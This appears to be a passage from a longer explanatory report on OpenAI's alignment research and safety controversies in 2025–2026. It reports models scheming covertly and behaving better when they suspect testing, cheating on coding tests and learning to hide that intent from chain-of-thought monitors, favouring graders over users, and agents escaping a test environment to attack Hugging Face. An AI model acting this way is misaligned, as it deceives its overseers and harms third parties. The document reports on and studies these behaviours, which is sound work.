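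Neither OpenAI nor the Financial Times disputes that OpenAI has divided the Preparedness team's work by subject, but they disagree about whether that counts as disbanding the team. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. A spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the spokesperson as saying that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

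That division also began earlier than the dispute suggests. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete in 2025 that several teams were already sharing the preparedness work. Whether somebody still considers the risks together matters more than the team's name. For example, a model that is good at both hacking and improving other models could be more dangerous than either test alone would show. OpenAI's answer implies that considering the risks together is now Jain's job.

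### Training models to reason about safety rules

Much of OpenAI's published alignment research since 2024 has been about reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Researchers call this writing the chain of thought.

Guan, Joglekar and colleagues introduced one method in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024). Manas Joglekar had worked on the weak-to-strong paper, and Glaese, Jain and Heidecke also co-wrote the new one. The researchers give a model written safety rules along with a request, and keep the answers whose reasoning applies the rules well. They then remove the rules and train the model on the same requests, reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, another model, which is given the rules, grades the answers.

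In ordinary RLHF, a model infers the rules from many human choices. Here it learns the rules directly and practices applying them, which should help it handle requests unlike those in its training.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, tried using the method to reduce scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that people did not intend. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), they trained OpenAI's o3 model on rules against deceiving people or acting covertly. After the training, o3 acted covertly in 0.4 percent of cases across 26 tests, down from 13 percent.

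The improvement is large, but the model often wrote in its chain of thought that it was probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a related finding from later work with OpenAI: as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favor what a grader prefers over what the user asked for.

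This research addresses only part of the Superalignment team's problem. It works only if someone has written rules that cover the situation and the grader can tell whether an answer follows them. If a superhuman model writes code that nobody understands, a rule against hidden flaws won't help the grader find them.

### Reading what models write to themselves

Two former members of the Superalignment team, Bowen Baker and Leo Gao, worked on a method closer to the team's original experiment. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), a weaker model, GPT-4o, monitored a stronger model's coding for cheating, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. GPT-4o detected 95 percent of cases of two common kinds of cheating when it could read the stronger model's chain of thought, and 60 percent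 when it had only the model's actions and output.

So a weak model can supervise a strong one quite well if the strong one writes down what it is doing. But this supervision is easy to undermine. When the researchers penalized the strong model for thoughts the monitor flagged, it kept cheating but learned to leave its intentions out of its chain of thought. They recommended that developers avoid such training, even though it makes a model look better behaved at first.

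Monitoring also depends on how developers build their models. In 2025 Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had not yet joined OpenAI, led a paper arguing that companies should preserve the ability to read models' reasoning. Baker and Jasmine Wang were among the co-authors. By the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of the steps. A monitor that reads the chain of thought might then miss most of the model's planning.

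### The automated researcher returns

OpenAI also aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It would resemble the automated alignment researcher that the Superalignment team planned to build, but it is meant for AI research in general, so it could speed up work on capabilities as well as alignment.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had met its earlier goal of building an "automated research intern". The system does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

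Jan Leike wanted the team's automated researcher to be nearly finished by mid-2026, so OpenAI's progress on research tasks is not very far behind his timetable. But his plan also required evidence that the system was trustworthy enough to align its successors, and a count of completed tasks doesn't provide that.

### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI allowed METR to investigate. Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, to help analyze the records.

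At the same time, Balesni was campaigning to keep models' reasoning readable. Greenblatt had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid more opaque designs, and Balesni shared it in an internal channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni said that OpenAI had authorized him to speak with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the new proposal before showing it to him.

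On September 1, The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made it more capable but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", and OpenAI began looking for the report's source. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, security staff asked Balesni, Korbak and Wang to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages in chats with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal. A week later, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as October 1.

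Balesni and Korbak had joined OpenAI after the Superalignment team closed, and there is no public evidence that Wang was on it. They gave different accounts of what the company had told them:

- Korbak said the reason was how he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduced.
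- Balesni said he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to mean that OpenAI suspected him of leaking.
- Wang said the reason was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. According to her, she had asked OpenAI to remove her access almost a year earlier, and had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

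OpenAI's research leaders replied on October 9 that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and that OpenAI did not fire people for raising concerns. They did not say what the breach was. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that Signal was not an approved way to communicate, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings. She also said OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself, so it is unclear what the company thinks Wang did wrong.

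OpenAI had a plausible reason to investigate, because the design of its best model is a valuable secret and somebody appeared to have leaked it. But a suspected leak is not evidence that these three people were responsible. This may be impossible to settle, because the chats that could have proved either side right were set to disappear and have been deleted. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley.

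Their earlier public criticism can also support either side. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. OpenAI had evidently tolerated this for some time, so criticism alone seems unlikely to explain the firings. But by September the researchers were also working with outsiders on matters that affected the company's most valuable model, and OpenAI may have been much less willing to tolerate that.

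### What the researchers asked for

On October 8, the three posted a letter addressed to OpenAI's board members, the Safety and Security Committee and two other advisory bodies, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its safety researchers talk openly with researchers elsewhere. They also wanted written rules for working with outside groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

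OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, but general principles are easy to agree with. A better test is whether it writes the rules they requested, because employees could then check whether a conversation like Balesni's with Greenblatt was allowed. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He and the others have an interest in saying so, but three unexplained dismissals on one day could easily cause that fear.

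### What outside assessors can see

On September 12, before the dismissals, Altman had promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. OpenAI announced the first four organizations on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will use interpretability to study models while they train.

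Several of these tasks come from the Superalignment team's plan, which included checks on a model's behavior and its internals. Unlike in that plan, people outside OpenAI will do some of the checking.

But they will have less freedom than employees. Apollo is sending six people for four months, and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Employees need approval for substantive conversations with Apollo's staff. OpenAI said assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the arrangement over time.

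The terms for publishing are more generous. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavorable. Apollo may also tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This makes the dismissals especially damaging, because an assessor often needs an employee to point out the problem. Wang said she was worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

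### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports on new models, resigned after the dismissals and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. He had joined OpenAI in 2023 as head of policy planning, and there is no public evidence that he was on the Superalignment team. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* calls him the leader of safety systems, but Heidecke and then Jain held that job, so he probably led only part of the department's work.

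Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* quotes him as writing that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. He blamed a culture of people who had succeeded through confidence and expected to solve problems as they came up. He wanted AI companies to learn from fields with more experience of safety, such as nuclear power and aviation, according to Business Today's *'Not nearly careful enough'*.

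Robinson also called for new science to ensure that more capable models make safe choices "when we aren't looking", which is very close to the task OpenAI gave the Superalignment team in 2023. OpenAI answered that it was working with more outside evaluators, monitoring models more closely during training, and pausing training or holding models back when necessary. It had withheld one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. But Robinson complained that people don't yet know how to make much stronger models safe, and a pause helps only if researchers use the time to learn how.

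### How far the comparison with 2024 holds

Robinson's case is the closest to Leike's. Both resigned and said publicly that OpenAI was moving too fast on products to take proper care. Robinson did not complain about compute, though, and he reported on the company's models, while Leike researched how to align future ones.

The dismissals are more like Leopold Aschenbrenner's in April 2024. He too believed OpenAI accused him of leaking because he had raised concerns. But in his case, OpenAI pointed to a particular line in the document he had shared. Korbak, Balesni and Wang say nobody has told them in writing what information they mishandled, so they have much less to respond to.

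In 2024, the Superalignment team was preparing for models that did not yet exist, and its members disagreed with OpenAI's leaders over how much to spend on that work. In 2026, the models had already escaped from a test and attacked another company. The new dispute was mostly about what outsiders should be allowed to see and whether OpenAI should give up a more powerful design to keep its models readable. Losing researchers then probably did more immediate harm, because two of the three had been helping to investigate the attack.

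Former employees can speak more freely than they could in early May 2024. Korbak, Balesni and Wang criticized OpenAI under their own names within about a week of losing their jobs, while most of the people who described the Superalignment team's compute shortage stayed anonymous. California's new law on reporting catastrophic risks would only partly help such researchers, because it does not protect conversations with an outside evaluator.

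OpenAI also faces far more outside scrutiny. On November 16, the day OpenAI announced the assessors, California's attorney general sued the company over the Hugging Face attack, which his office called one of at least 80 cyber incidents. According to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), he blamed a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had been open about the problem and that every major AI company had found it. The attorney general also alleges in the complaint that OpenAI has answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. No court has tested these allegations.
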